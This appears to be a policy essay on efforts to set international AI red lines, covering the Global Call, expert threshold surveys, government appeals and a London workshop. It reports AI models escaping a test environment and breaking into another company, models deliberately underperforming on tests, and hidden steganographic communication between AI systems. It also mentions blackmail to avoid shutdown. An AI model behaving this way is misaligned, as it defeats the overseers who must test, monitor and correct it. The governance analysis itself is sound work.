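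Segerie also offered some lines from OpenAI's safety framework that he considered ready for use. One concerns a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's policy for a model at that level was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This line has a recognisable trigger and a consequence, so it answers Habryka better than anything in the FAQ did at the time, although it is a conditional halt rather than a permanent prohibition.

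The campaign has since moved towards the critic's position. By July 2026, the FAQ on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website listed ten examples, including new ones on children's safety and on large-scale persuasion by AI that outperforms human experts. The organisers had also expanded the cyber example. It now covers, among other things, AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces" the defenders who patch them. An evaluator could start to measure this by comparing how long a model takes to produce a working attack with how long defenders take to issue a fix. The revised wording still does not specify which defenders the AI must outpace, or on how many flaws, for its lead to count as systematic.

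At the Security Council session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for AI never to lower the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons. The critic pointed out that this line had already been crossed, since AI systems already gave a little help with biological weapons, and asked whether Guterres wanted to ban all AI development immediately. Segerie replied that the line was Guterres's and not the campaign's, and agreed that some red lines are useless. But the objection also applies to the campaign's own weapons example, which forbids deploying systems that "facilitate" weapons development and sets no minimum, so even a very small amount of help could breach it.

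The critic also noted that people already use AI for mass surveillance and to impersonate humans. The objection is much weaker here, because legislators usually ban a use when somebody is already engaged in it, and the ban requires them to stop. Existing breaches are a serious problem only for capability red lines. If models on the market already have a forbidden capability, governments must either withdraw them or move the line.

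Self-replication shows how people come to move a red line. When the Fudan study of December 2024 came up on LessWrong, Segerie said it showed that AI systems could replicate in principle, but that they were not yet capable of doing so "at full scale on the internet". The FAQ's example doesn't mention scale, so he was narrowing the prohibition after a study had reported a breach. A later forum post, *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, says this is what usually happens: a capability arrives, developers deploy it, and people then argue about definitions.

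To show that the campaign's examples were too loose, Habryka wrote three more in the same style. They would ban AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population, systems that communicate inaccurate information or serve propaganda, and systems that take water from communities with a shortage. Habryka considered all three terrible policies and found nothing in the campaign's material that ruled them out.

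Segerie answered that the Call names the risks it covers, including misuse and systemic risks in its first paragraph. But that paragraph mentions both "mass unemployment" and "widespread disinformation". The critic is entirely right on this point, because by Segerie's own reading two of the three parodies address risks that the signatories wanted governments to prevent.

Criteria like the World Economic Forum's would exclude these bans. Many governments and voters accept that new technology causes some job losses, so a ban on AI that takes jobs fails the test of obvious unacceptability, however precisely it is worded. A ban on inaccurate statements would make every existing chatbot illegal. Local or national authorities usually handle water shortages, and can do so without a treaty. The Call's demand for "clear and verifiable" lines against "universally unacceptable" risks is a start on such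 criteria, but the organisers had not applied them to their own examples.

The critic's last worry was that signatories had very different prohibitions in mind and would fall out when they discovered this. Segerie conceded that negotiations could be painful, but replied that countries had managed to conclude other treaties. He also thought the campaign's some 300 media mentions were worthwhile even if the policy never came about. Both are probably right. The text was vague enough for both PauseAI and OpenAI's chief scientist to sign, but this postponed their disagreement.

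Other readers were more concerned about enforcement. One objected that the organisers had cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although it contained no verification measures and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Segerie said the organisers knew this history and had asked for verification and enforcement because of it. He favoured inspections of AI companies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. David Manheim, also writing on LessWrong, accepts red lines "if, and only if, they have force behind them". He compares red lines without force to a town that keeps moving its "do not drink below this line" sign further down as the reservoir empties. Clearer examples alone would not meet this objection, because even a precise line can be moved.

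### The missing line on superintelligence

One LessWrong reader thought the list omitted the most important red line, a ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people roughly as people surpass animals). Bans on particular weapons or on self-replication might do little to restrain such a system. The reader asked whether the organisers had avoided the subject to win signatures, and whether that would make it seem less serious.

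The Call partly addresses superintelligence by warning that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". Segerie replied that the organisers also wanted to stop the precursors to superintelligence, which was why the self-replication example covered systems that significantly improve themselves. He had a reasonable case for this approach. He considers superintelligence a "very blurry" concept, and a regulator who waited for proof of it would be acting after the dangerous system had been built.

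The reader then asked what the precursor line would forbid in practice. AI companies already use AI to write code, help design chips and evaluate models. If the ban covered only fully autonomous self-improvement, a company could easily comply by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposed, and the approvals might barely slow the process. A ban on partial automation would require measuring how much of the research the AI was doing. The reader suggested limiting models' abilities directly instead of restricting research methods, for instance by capping a model's score on long real-world tasks such as running a small business or managing a software project.

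That proposal has a clearer trigger, but it would also stop many useful products, and a high score at running a business is only loosely related to the danger. On balance, the objection to the FAQ's wording is right, because "significantly improving themselves" does not tell a company which of its current practices are illegal. But the objection does not show that the organisers should have started with a ban on superintelligence, whose threshold is at least as hard to define. Self-improvement has since become a separate campaign, and civil-society groups issued a statement on it in September 2026.

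### How CeSIA proposed to choose

Segerie told Habryka that the next step was to push for concrete red lines, and that he had run a workshop that same day to prioritise them. A series of workshops followed. In the months after the launch, CeSIA also published a research agenda that includes several projects on how to select red lines.

One option is a survey of which red lines people would put first and which mechanisms they would use to enforce them. CeSIA suggested asking a wide range of civil society organisations, or convening citizens' juries, in which members of the public deliberate before giving a verdict. Either would show which lines have support, but a technical review would still be needed to establish whether the prohibitions are testable.

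Another project is a paper on the advantages, disadvantages and costs of each candidate. CeSIA warned that some red lines could do more harm than good and thought the campaign should probably keep to severe international risks. That limit would have given the organisers an answer to Habryka's parodies, since few people would class a local water shortage as a severe international risk. It would also make chatbot disclosure, one of the easiest of their eight examples to test, harder to justify, because a company that breaks the rule in one country does not obviously endanger others.

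CeSIA also wanted researchers to look for lines that rival states could accept, by studying public statements, military doctrine and strategic analysis to find out which AI capabilities each state fears or considers destabilising. Whether states fear the same capabilities is a better guide than whether they use the same terms, but a government may fear a capability in other hands and still want it for itself, as with offensive cyber tools. Biological misuse is a more promising candidate for agreement between the United States and China, because a terrorist group with an engineered pathogen would threaten both countries and neither gains anything by letting such a group have one.

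Another project was to compare the thresholds companies had already published and merge them into a common minimum. CeSIA proposed starting with the limits on automated AI research in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. If the project worked, campaigners could tell governments that every major developer already accepted a given line. But the common minimum may be weak, and CeSIA itself described many of the companies' red lines as weak or vague.

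The agenda also includes a cautionary example from 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. CeSIA considered this caution reasonable given what people knew at the time, but thought in hindsight that a ban on models at the level of GPT-3, the next in the series, would probably have been a mistake. Campaigners who demand bans too early may be ignored later, when the danger is real.

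CeSIA was just as worried about drawing lines too late. It did not expect a sudden jump between GPT-5 and superintelligence, or a major accident that would alert everyone in time, so it wanted useful red lines in place before a point of no return that people might pass without noticing. The two warnings conflict, and the agenda does not explain how to tell whether a line is too early or too late. The GPT-2 case suggests that tying lines to specific harms would help. Banning anything more capable than GPT-2 would have treated general ability as the danger. If the ban had instead covered a specific harm, such as measurable help in making a pathogen, it would have allowed GPT-3 if it gave no such help, and would still apply to a later model that did.

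A widely noticed accident occurred in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charbel-Raphael, the head of one of the groups that had organised the Call ten months earlier, treated the incident as a possible warning shot and urged campaigners to turn it into policy. He complained that OpenAI had certified some of its own safeguards as adequate. He also wrote that it was time to set out the red lines, and the conditions for lifting a pause, more clearly, which was much the same as what his critic had asked for.

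### What governments did about the deadline

Yoshua Bengio presented the Call at the Security Council session in September 2025. Guterres asked for a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and China and France spoke in favour of human control over such weapons. Segerie concluded that almost all the council's members favoured "AI regulation or setting red lines". That doesn't show how many favoured red lines, since a government can support regulation in general and reject every prohibition on the campaign's list.

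A year later, several appeals and agreements followed in quick succession. On 7 September 2026, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on what AI should never be permitted to do. He addressed the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains. According to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), he asked the Human Rights Council, "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" Türk also proposed something close to a trigger, saying that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

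This is a clearer trigger than most of the FAQ's examples, because investigators can usually establish whether a system escaped. But it takes effect only after a system has escaped, so it cannot prevent the first escape. If governments had adopted it before July, OpenAI's models would have crossed it that month. Türk could appeal to governments but had no power to commit them to anything.

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The 22 leaders who endorsed it at the launch included those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The leaders asked companies for independent evaluation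 and mandatory testing before deployment, and asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

Some coverage made the leaders' statement sound firmer than it was. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that they had urged "binding safety measures". The tests they want would be mandatory, but the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the leaders do not ask outright for a slowdown. Their three demands do not include a ban on any use,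 behaviour or capability, and the consequence they describe for a model that crosses a future threshold is a meeting.

The Global Call has more powerful signatories than the earlier texts, including former presidents and ministers. Its text contains no bans, though its FAQ lists eight. The scientists in Beijing, who held no office, agreed on five. Leaders in office would have to enforce whatever they signed, which may be why they asked for an institution first.

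During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November 2026, and agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, compares this with the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. The hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas the United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident, and it is unclear what either government must report. An agreed list of incidents could later become a list of triggers and would be less to negotiate than a treaty, so the dialogue may matter more for red lines than its modest results suggest.

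The last of these texts is the Paris Call for AI safety of 9 November. It concluded a meeting at which President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in person and by video, including the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan, the US Treasury secretary and executives of seven AI companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarizes the call from the French presidency's communiqué. Governments, developers and researchers committed to creating a common framework for evaluating advanced models. Evaluators would pay particular attention to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and would put non-sensitive results in a public repository. The signatories also promised better warnings of serious incidents and agreed to study a mechanism for international cooperation.

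These are three of the dangers in the FAQ, and the evaluations could supply the tests that its examples lack. But the participants did not say which result should stop a release, and the communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions, Libnanews (2026) reports. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might take different approaches to monitoring models. That falls short of the "shared thresholds" that the signatories of the Global Call asked for.

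Macron went further on children's safety, telling the newspaper Les Echos that governments must ban any uses of AI that put children at risk, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He also said that companies would accept audits and certification of their models before children used them, under a charter due the following day. The Global Call's organisers had added a similar demand to their FAQ, where the example on children's safety includes mandatory assessments before deployment.

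The Paris communiqué comes closest to a red line on termination. In it, developers of advanced models promised to set up mechanisms for interrupting them, while the FAQ's example would forbid anyone to build a model that people could not shut down. Both might require the same engineering, but they differ in what happens to a developer that fails to do it, and the communiqué names no penalty.

By early December 2026, none of these appeals and agreements had produced the operational red lines that the Global Call demanded by the end of the month. They also fell short of the organisers' more modest plan, because neither the leaders' September call, which asked states to explore an institution, nor the Paris text opened negotiations on a list of prohibitions.

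## What 166 experts said a good threshold needs

A year before the Global Call asked governments for "clear and verifiable" red lines, Schuett and colleagues asked experts what qualities a good threshold should have. Their survey covered red lines as well as capability, risk and compute thresholds. It was a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD's AI policy unit (OECD.AI) and the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

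The survey's organizers invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of them took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"), and could also answer "I don't know". Yoshua Bengio and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who both later promoted the Global Call, took part, as did employees of Google and Microsoft. Nearly half of those who named a country lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 on the opening statements to about 113 on the closing ones.

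The sample probably leans towards people who favour thresholds, since people who think they are pointless have little reason to rate 98 statements about them. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they concede that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds were suitable. Some participants raised doubts anyway. AI researchers interviewed later for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* were split on whether red lines would work.

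The OECD's *Seeking your views* announced a separate public consultation, open to anyone from late July to 1 October 2024. It had six open-ended questions and drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the survey. Analysts counted how many participants raised each point. These counts are not comparable with the survey's averages, because participants may have agreed with points they did not mention.

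### Verifiable, up to date and enforceable

Of the 98 statements, respondents agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold (an average of 1.56, about midway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree"). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47) and enforceable by governments (1.46). These three scores are too close to rank one quality above another.

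Endorsing verifiability is easier than providing it, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that only about half of the prohibitions on how people use general-purpose AI specify a way to detect a breach.

Schuett and colleagues used "future-proof" to mean that thresholds should be "updated periodically according to the state of the art". The term can suggest a threshold that never needs changing, and they acknowledge that it may have confused people. An evaluator who replaces a virology test because models have memorised the answers leaves the prohibition where it was, but a regulator who raises the permitted score whenever a new model reaches it gradually removes the prohibition. Both are periodic updates, so a respondent could agree with the statement while wanting only one of them.

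Respondents agreed much less strongly that thresholds should be quantitative. That statement averaged 0.62, even though its wording allowed a range of values instead of a single figure. It also had the largest neutral share of any statement, with 32.2 per cent neither agreeing nor disagreeing. One reason may be that only some prohibitions need a number. A ban on "meaningful" uplift needs one, but a ban on breaking into computers does not.

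Respondents also agreed that thresholds should be justified (1.42), meaning that each should rest on an explicit argument for why systems beyond it would pose severe risks. This is close to the World Economic Forum's criterion of obvious unacceptability, but more useful for drafting, because an argument is most necessary where the harm is not obvious. Respondents were less sure how to justify a risk threshold, and no method they rated scored above 0.63.

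International harmonisation, similar to the Forum's universality criterion, scored 1.14. Almost two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposed a method for deriving common thresholds, but still lacked the expert estimates of uplift it needed for biological risks.

### Who should set thresholds and who should check them

Respondents disagreed most strongly with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They also opposed having companies set thresholds for now and governments take over later (−1.03), although companies had promised in Seoul four months earlier to set their own.

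Respondents also did not support governments as the sole authority (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a meeting of some of these groups at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where people from the nuclear and aviation industries joined Google DeepMind, Meta, non-profit organisations and the EU AI Office to discuss the role of thresholds. The meeting was not intended to set any.

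Two concerns explain the distrust of companies. Respondents agreed, almost as strongly as they did on verification, that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks, intentionally or not, to stay below them (1.44). For checking whether a system had exceeded a threshold, they favoured accredited third parties (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) and companies (0.79). The small gap between state bodies and companies is surprising, given how firmly respondents rejected companies as rule-makers. Respondents could agree with every option, so they may have wanted both companies and outsiders to test the companies' models.

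Private-sector respondents differed from the rest on several statements. They slightly opposed using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny (an average of −0.2, against 0.8 for everyone else) and having separate thresholds for open models (−0.4 against 0.5). They were less keen for companies to tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.3), and less worried that limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (0.7 against 1.5). People who work for AI companies may know the strengths of these evaluations better, or may have an interest in trusting them.

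The evidence for these differences is weak. About 25 respondents worked in the private sector, but the published averages suggest that the comparison used only 12 of them and 33 other respondents, since every average is a multiple of 1/12 for the private-sector group and 1/33 for the others. With 98 statements to compare, some gaps would also appear by chance.

### When to pause: red lines and capability thresholds

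Experts answered many of the same survey questions about red lines and capability thresholds, so their answers show how much they thought the consequences of the two should differ. The table gives the average agreement for each.

| Statement | Red lines | Capability thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some thresholds should be of this kind | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| They should determine whether to pause development | 0.93 | 0.50 |
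| They should determine whether to roll back or shut down a deployed system | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| A company that exceeds one should pause development and deployment | 1.27 | 0.83, if it cannot implement adequate mitigations |
| It should notify its board | 1.38 | 1.20 |
| It should notify an independent public body | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| It should notify the government | 1.26 | 1.04 |

Respondents were slightly more in favour of having capability thresholds than red lines, but they wanted red lines to have stronger consequences. The gap was widest on pausing, where red lines scored 0.43 points higher on whether they should determine a pause in development and 0.44 points higher on whether a company that exceeds them should stop. These two pairs of statements were worded differently and came from different parts of the questionnaire, so phrasing alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Pausing development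 at a capability threshold was also one of the most divisive ideas in the survey, and 21.7 per cent of respondents were neutral on it.

Much of this follows from the definitions. Companies usually respond to a capability threshold by adding safeguards, a use of thresholds that respondents strongly supported (1.21). A red line concerns a capability that no safeguard makes acceptable, and anyone who accepts that definition has little reason to let the company continue. The score of 1.27 therefore reflects support for a strict consequence once a red line exists, not agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

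The definitions only partly explain why support for a pause was weaker at a capability threshold than at a red line. The statement about pausing at a capability threshold assumed that the company could not implement adequate mitigations, so the model could be as dangerous as one that had crossed a red line. Some respondents may have expected the company to find a safeguard eventually, and others may have reacted to the word "unacceptable" in the definition of a red line.

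One advantage of red lines is that nobody has to decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate. A capability threshold requires that decision, and survey respondents agreed that it was still unclear which safeguards would be adequate at a given level of capability (1.13). But a red line would stop a useful model even if a good safeguard for it existed.

Pausing development also requires testing during development. Respondents supported testing before deployment (1.46) much more than testing during training (0.83). A company that tests only finished models can keep a dangerous one off the market, but if the red line forbids building such a model, the company has already crossed it.

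### Goodhart's law

Respondents agreed that thresholds can be subject to Goodhart's law (1.20), usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Regulators often cannot measure danger directly, so they measure something that tends to accompany it. Once the measurement has consequences, developers have a reason to change the result, and may be able to do so without making the model safer.

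Participants in the consultation raised this problem mainly about compute. Suppose a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the EU's threshold. The developer then cleans its training data and improves its algorithms, and can train an equally dangerous model with 60 per cent less compute. The new model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The threshold fails whether the developer did this to save money or to avoid regulation, though only the second case is an example of Goodhart's law.

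Fourteen of the 45 participants said compute thresholds could quickly become outdated, and 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) nevertheless argued that compute was the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that deserve oversight, partly because it correlates with capabilities and risks. The two positions are compatible if compute is only a first filter. A model that falls below the threshold escapes extra scrutiny, which is a real loss, but no regulator has declared it safe. Most participants who discussed compute thresholds took a similar view, and 26 said regulators should not use them in isolation.

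Capability tests have the same weakness. A developer could train a model to fail a known biology test while leaving most of its biology knowledge intact. The model could also underperform deliberately, and the UK AI Security Institute found that some models can do this when told to. An independent tester who used unpublished questions and changed them regularly would make both harder, which is a good practical reason for thresholds to be verifiable and up to date.

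The problem is likely to be worst for red lines on capabilities. A company gains little by manipulating a test if a high score only means it must notify the government, but it has far more reason to try if the same score stops the release of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The strict consequence that respondents favoured for red lines therefore makes independent testing more important.

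Goodhart's law is less of a problem when the trigger is the prohibited act itself. A city government that complies with a ban on social scoring by no longer scoring its citizens has done what the legislators wanted. But a red line on engineered pathogens has to be triggered before the prohibited act occurs.

### Later surveys and the missing ranking

Schuett and colleagues reprint the five Beijing red lines as examples, but their questionnaire did not ask about any of them. Respondents said what a threshold should be like, without saying which dangers most needed one. In the consultation, however, three participants named self-replication as a red line. Because the survey defined red lines by capability, its results also provide little information about bans on uses such as social scoring.

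The answers are also old. Schuett and colleagues published them on 29 August 2025 but had collected them by October 2024, before the Fudan studies, the Forum's list, the Global Call and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. That incident may have made experts more willing to pause development, but nobody has repeated the survey.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study, from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing other people's reasons. The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information as the most severe risks.

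This ranking is only a partial guide to choosing red lines. Most of the candidates fall into the top category, dangerous capabilities, which includes deception, weapons development, cyber-offence, persuasion and self-proliferation, and the ranking doesn't compare them with each other. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to release AI systems before they are safe, may be just as severe, but it is hard to word as a prohibition because there is no single act to ban. One of Habryka's parodies was a ban on false information.

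The Delphi study also asked what would happen if organisations put pragmatic mitigations in place. The experts still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These were dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; power centralisation; environmental harm; and inequality and unemployment. The list could help find red lines because it identifies dangers that safeguards do not remove. But a red line also needs a specific act or capability that a government could reasonably forbid, since even Habryka's other two parodies, the bans on AI that takes jobs and AI that takes scarce water, would address risks on this list. The percentages are averages of experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as real-world frequencies.

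Other surveys have reached different groups. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what more than 4,000 AI researchers said when asked an open question about what worried them most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers the views of 111 national security practitioners on the risks and opportunities of AI. Such worries can suggest candidates for a list of red lines, but the people who hold them may not want a ban.

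The University of Maryland asked Americans more directly about a ban. It found that 74 per cent favoured working towards a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024. The question covered only one prohibition, so the result does not show whether people would put it ahead of others.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) comes closer to a ranking. In April 2026, YouGov asked 1,082 US adults whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do various things, showing each person 10 of 15 items. The largest majority, 92 per cent, opposed letting the tools generate sexually explicit content of children. 86 per cent opposed letting them give instructions for making illegal drugs, and 76 per cent opposed the same for weapons. The weapons item did not specify weapons of mass destruction, and no item covered self-replication or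 cyberattacks.

The poll is good evidence of public support for a red line on sexual content involving children, which was not among the Global Call's original eight examples. But 54 per cent of respondents would also forbid AI tools from providing medical information, even without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan, so a list chosen by majority vote would ban them from explaining the side effects of a common medicine.

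## The Athens Roundtable workshop and the series around it

On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors in London to propose AI red lines and discuss obstacles to enforcing them. The expert surveys had instead asked people to rate statements or risks written by others. The Future Society, one of the organisers of the Global Call, ran the session as part of the seventh edition of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The participants came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included people from the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and the companies that build the most advanced models.

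The participants met under the Chatham House rule, which let them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organisers transcribed and anonymised the discussions, analysed them with the help of the software platform deliberAIde, and published the results in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*.

### From a risk to a line

In facilitated groups, participants first named AI risks they thought should never be allowed and discussed which red lines would prevent them. They then considered whether those lines were politically feasible, whether breaches were measurable, and whether the terms were clear. Finally, they discussed how to advance the lines in the short, medium and long term.

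AI-generated sexual images of children show how these tests work. The proposed line is that advanced AI systems open to the public must not be able to generate them. Political support is strong, since hardly anyone defends the material. The definition is fairly clear too, because many countries' criminal law already contains one. Measurement is harder, because testers need many attempts to show that a system cannot do something, and in many countries each successful attempt would be a crime.

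The order of the steps affects which dangers get onto the list. The World Economic Forum's clarity criterion counted against dangers that are hard to observe, but the London groups chose a danger first and then considered how to measure it. Their list includes secret coordination between AI systems, even though The Future Society describes the signals involved as nearly impossible to detect with conventional monitoring.

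### The seven domains

The discussions produced seven domains of unacceptable risk, most of them with several proposed lines. The table gives one line for each.

| Domain | A line that participants discussed | Main hurdle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | No public release of systems able to shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy | Defining "material" manipulation and proving that a system caused a particular harm |
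| Loss of control | No direct access for advanced models to the hardware they run on, or to large financial and cloud services | A capable model could exploit a backdoor or persuade a person to act for it |
| CBRN weapons | No responses that can help malicious actors develop such weapons | Rivalry between major powers makes new treaties unlikely |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | No deployment of models capable of hidden communication | Conventional monitoring can hardly detect it |
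| Control of critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions in power, water or finance but never carry them out without human intervention | Governments fear the economic cost of adopting AI slowly |
| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | No selecting or attacking human targets without meaningful human control | Telling real review from rubber-stamping |
| Human rights and justice | No AI deciding criminal sentences or other life-altering legal questions | Companies may cite trade secrets to avoid explaining how a system reached its output |

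The Future Society does not list separate hurdles for the cyber and human rights domains. The cyber entry in the table comes from the organization's description of the risk, and the human rights entry comes from its general discussion of constraints.

Participants worried about AI that plans attacks by itself and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can respond, but neither of the two cyber red lines forbids such a system. One bans models capable of steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking output. A company could release a model that breaks into banks without crossing this line, as long as the model was incapable of hiding messages this way. The other line keeps sensitive data and infrastructure away from models that have not passed a rigorous security audit, but this protects a bank only from models the bank chooses to let into its systems.

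Some of the other proposals are not red lines. Under "human rights and justice", participants wanted everyone to be able to contest an AI-driven decision that materially affects their life. This right would be valuable, but it would regulate such decisions rather than prohibit them. The proposed ban on AI deciding criminal sentences is a use red line, and a court would know whether it was complying.

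### How much persuasion is too much

The proposed line on persuasion would bar a system from public release based on its ability to influence users' beliefs and feelings, regardless of its operator's intent. Few existing laws restrict systems by capability. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

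Participants suggested testing whether a system had crossed the line through uplift studies, which compare people working alone, people assisted by AI, and AI working alone. In a hypothetical example, researchers divide 3,000 undecided voters equally between a human campaigner, a campaigner assisted by AI, and an AI system. A week later, 6 per cent of the first group, 8 per cent of the second and 9 per cent of the third have adopted the view their persuader argued for. The AI system outperforms the unaided campaigner by three percentage points, which may not seem "material".

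However, a campaigner who holds 20 conversations a day at that rate changes one or two minds a day, while an AI system that holds a million conversations changes 90,000. Limiting how persuasive a system can be in each conversation would not address the scale that worried the participants. But a limit on the total number of minds changed would apply to any popular system, including one that talked people out of a conspiracy theory.

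Participants also proposed distinguishing unacceptable persuasion by its purpose. They singled out "secret loyalty", where a company covertly designs a system to serve its own interests, or those of a business deploying it, instead of the user's. Purpose is a better criterion for a regulator than the size of the effect, because an assistant that openly urges smokers to quit may change many minds without wronging anyone. If an assistant quietly steers patients towards its owner's pharmacy, it wrongs them even if few follow the advice. Investigators could look for secret loyalty in design documents, or check whether the advice changes when the owner has nothing to gain.

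But secret loyalty does not cover every harm in this domain. The groups also discussed chatbots that fuel delusions or encourage self-harm, even when nobody designed them to. They proposed a separate prohibition on guiding or encouraging self-harm, suicide or harm to others. Testers can check compliance with this behaviour red line by reading a system's replies.

Causation is harder to establish, because psychological harm varies from person to person and often appears late. Several participants argued that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" could mean the harm is never addressed. The demand is reasonable for shifts in opinion, which a trial can measure within weeks, but much less so for effects on a child's social development, because the child may have grown up before the evidence is available.

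Participants wanted standards for AI systems aimed at children to be as strict as those for medicines. Companies would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it and keep monitoring it afterwards. Others warned that broad restrictions could infringe children's freedom of expression or stop them learning to cope with a world full of AI.

The campaign later adopted some of these ideas. The FAQ on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website includes an example on children's safety that repeats the London session's demand for child-rights impact assessments and its reasoning that the harms are cumulative. The new example on persuasion compares systems with human experts, a clearer baseline than "material", but it prohibits deploying such a system only if someone also uses it to manipulate large populations. This makes it much closer to a use red line, and a regulator might have to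 wait for the manipulation to begin before acting.

### Basing a weapons line on existing treaties

Participants agreed more readily on the danger of CBRN weapons than on how to get governments to act. The United States and China are competing over AI, and some states value offensive CBRN capabilities, so participants saw little prospect of a new binding treaty. Several proposed using the existing treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and thought a new treaty might be weaker. Campaigners would bring test cases and ask international courts to rule that the existing prohibitions also cover what AI systems do.

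This approach has political advantages. Governments have already accepted that biological and chemical weapons are intolerable, so campaigners would not have to win that argument again. Although the United States opposed central global governance of AI, Segerie pointed out that President Trump had promised an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. That system would presumably use AI to police the treaty rather than police AI itself, but the promise suggests that the US government may listen to proposals tied to the treaty.

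The treaties are less helpful in defining a breach. They bind governments, which must then pass laws to bind companies, and they do not specify how much help from software counts as assistance. The nuclear treaty is the worst fit because it lets five states keep their weapons, whereas the proposed line would forbid helping any malicious actor.

The biological and chemical treaties also allow or prohibit an activity largely according to its purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating water and illegal as a weapon. Participants suggested guardrails to stop AI systems from generating formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that "could be used" to make CBRN agents. A literal reading of that wording would stop a chatbot from giving anyone the formula for chlorine. A purpose test would avoid this, but a chatbot often can't reliably tell what a user intends.

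Litigation would also be slow, and developers would probably have replaced the models in question by the time the International Court of Justice ruled. The court can decide disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction. Existing treaties can therefore justify a red line, but someone would still have to write the test for whether a model has crossed it.

Participants wanted coalitions of experts to turn specialist knowledge about weapons into terms that AI developers could use in their filters. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, has since made a start. According to the campaign's FAQ, it began a list of possible AI misuse risks in a March 2026 report. Such a list is likely to be more useful than a court ruling to an engineer deciding what a model should refuse.

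### Telling human control from rubber-stamping

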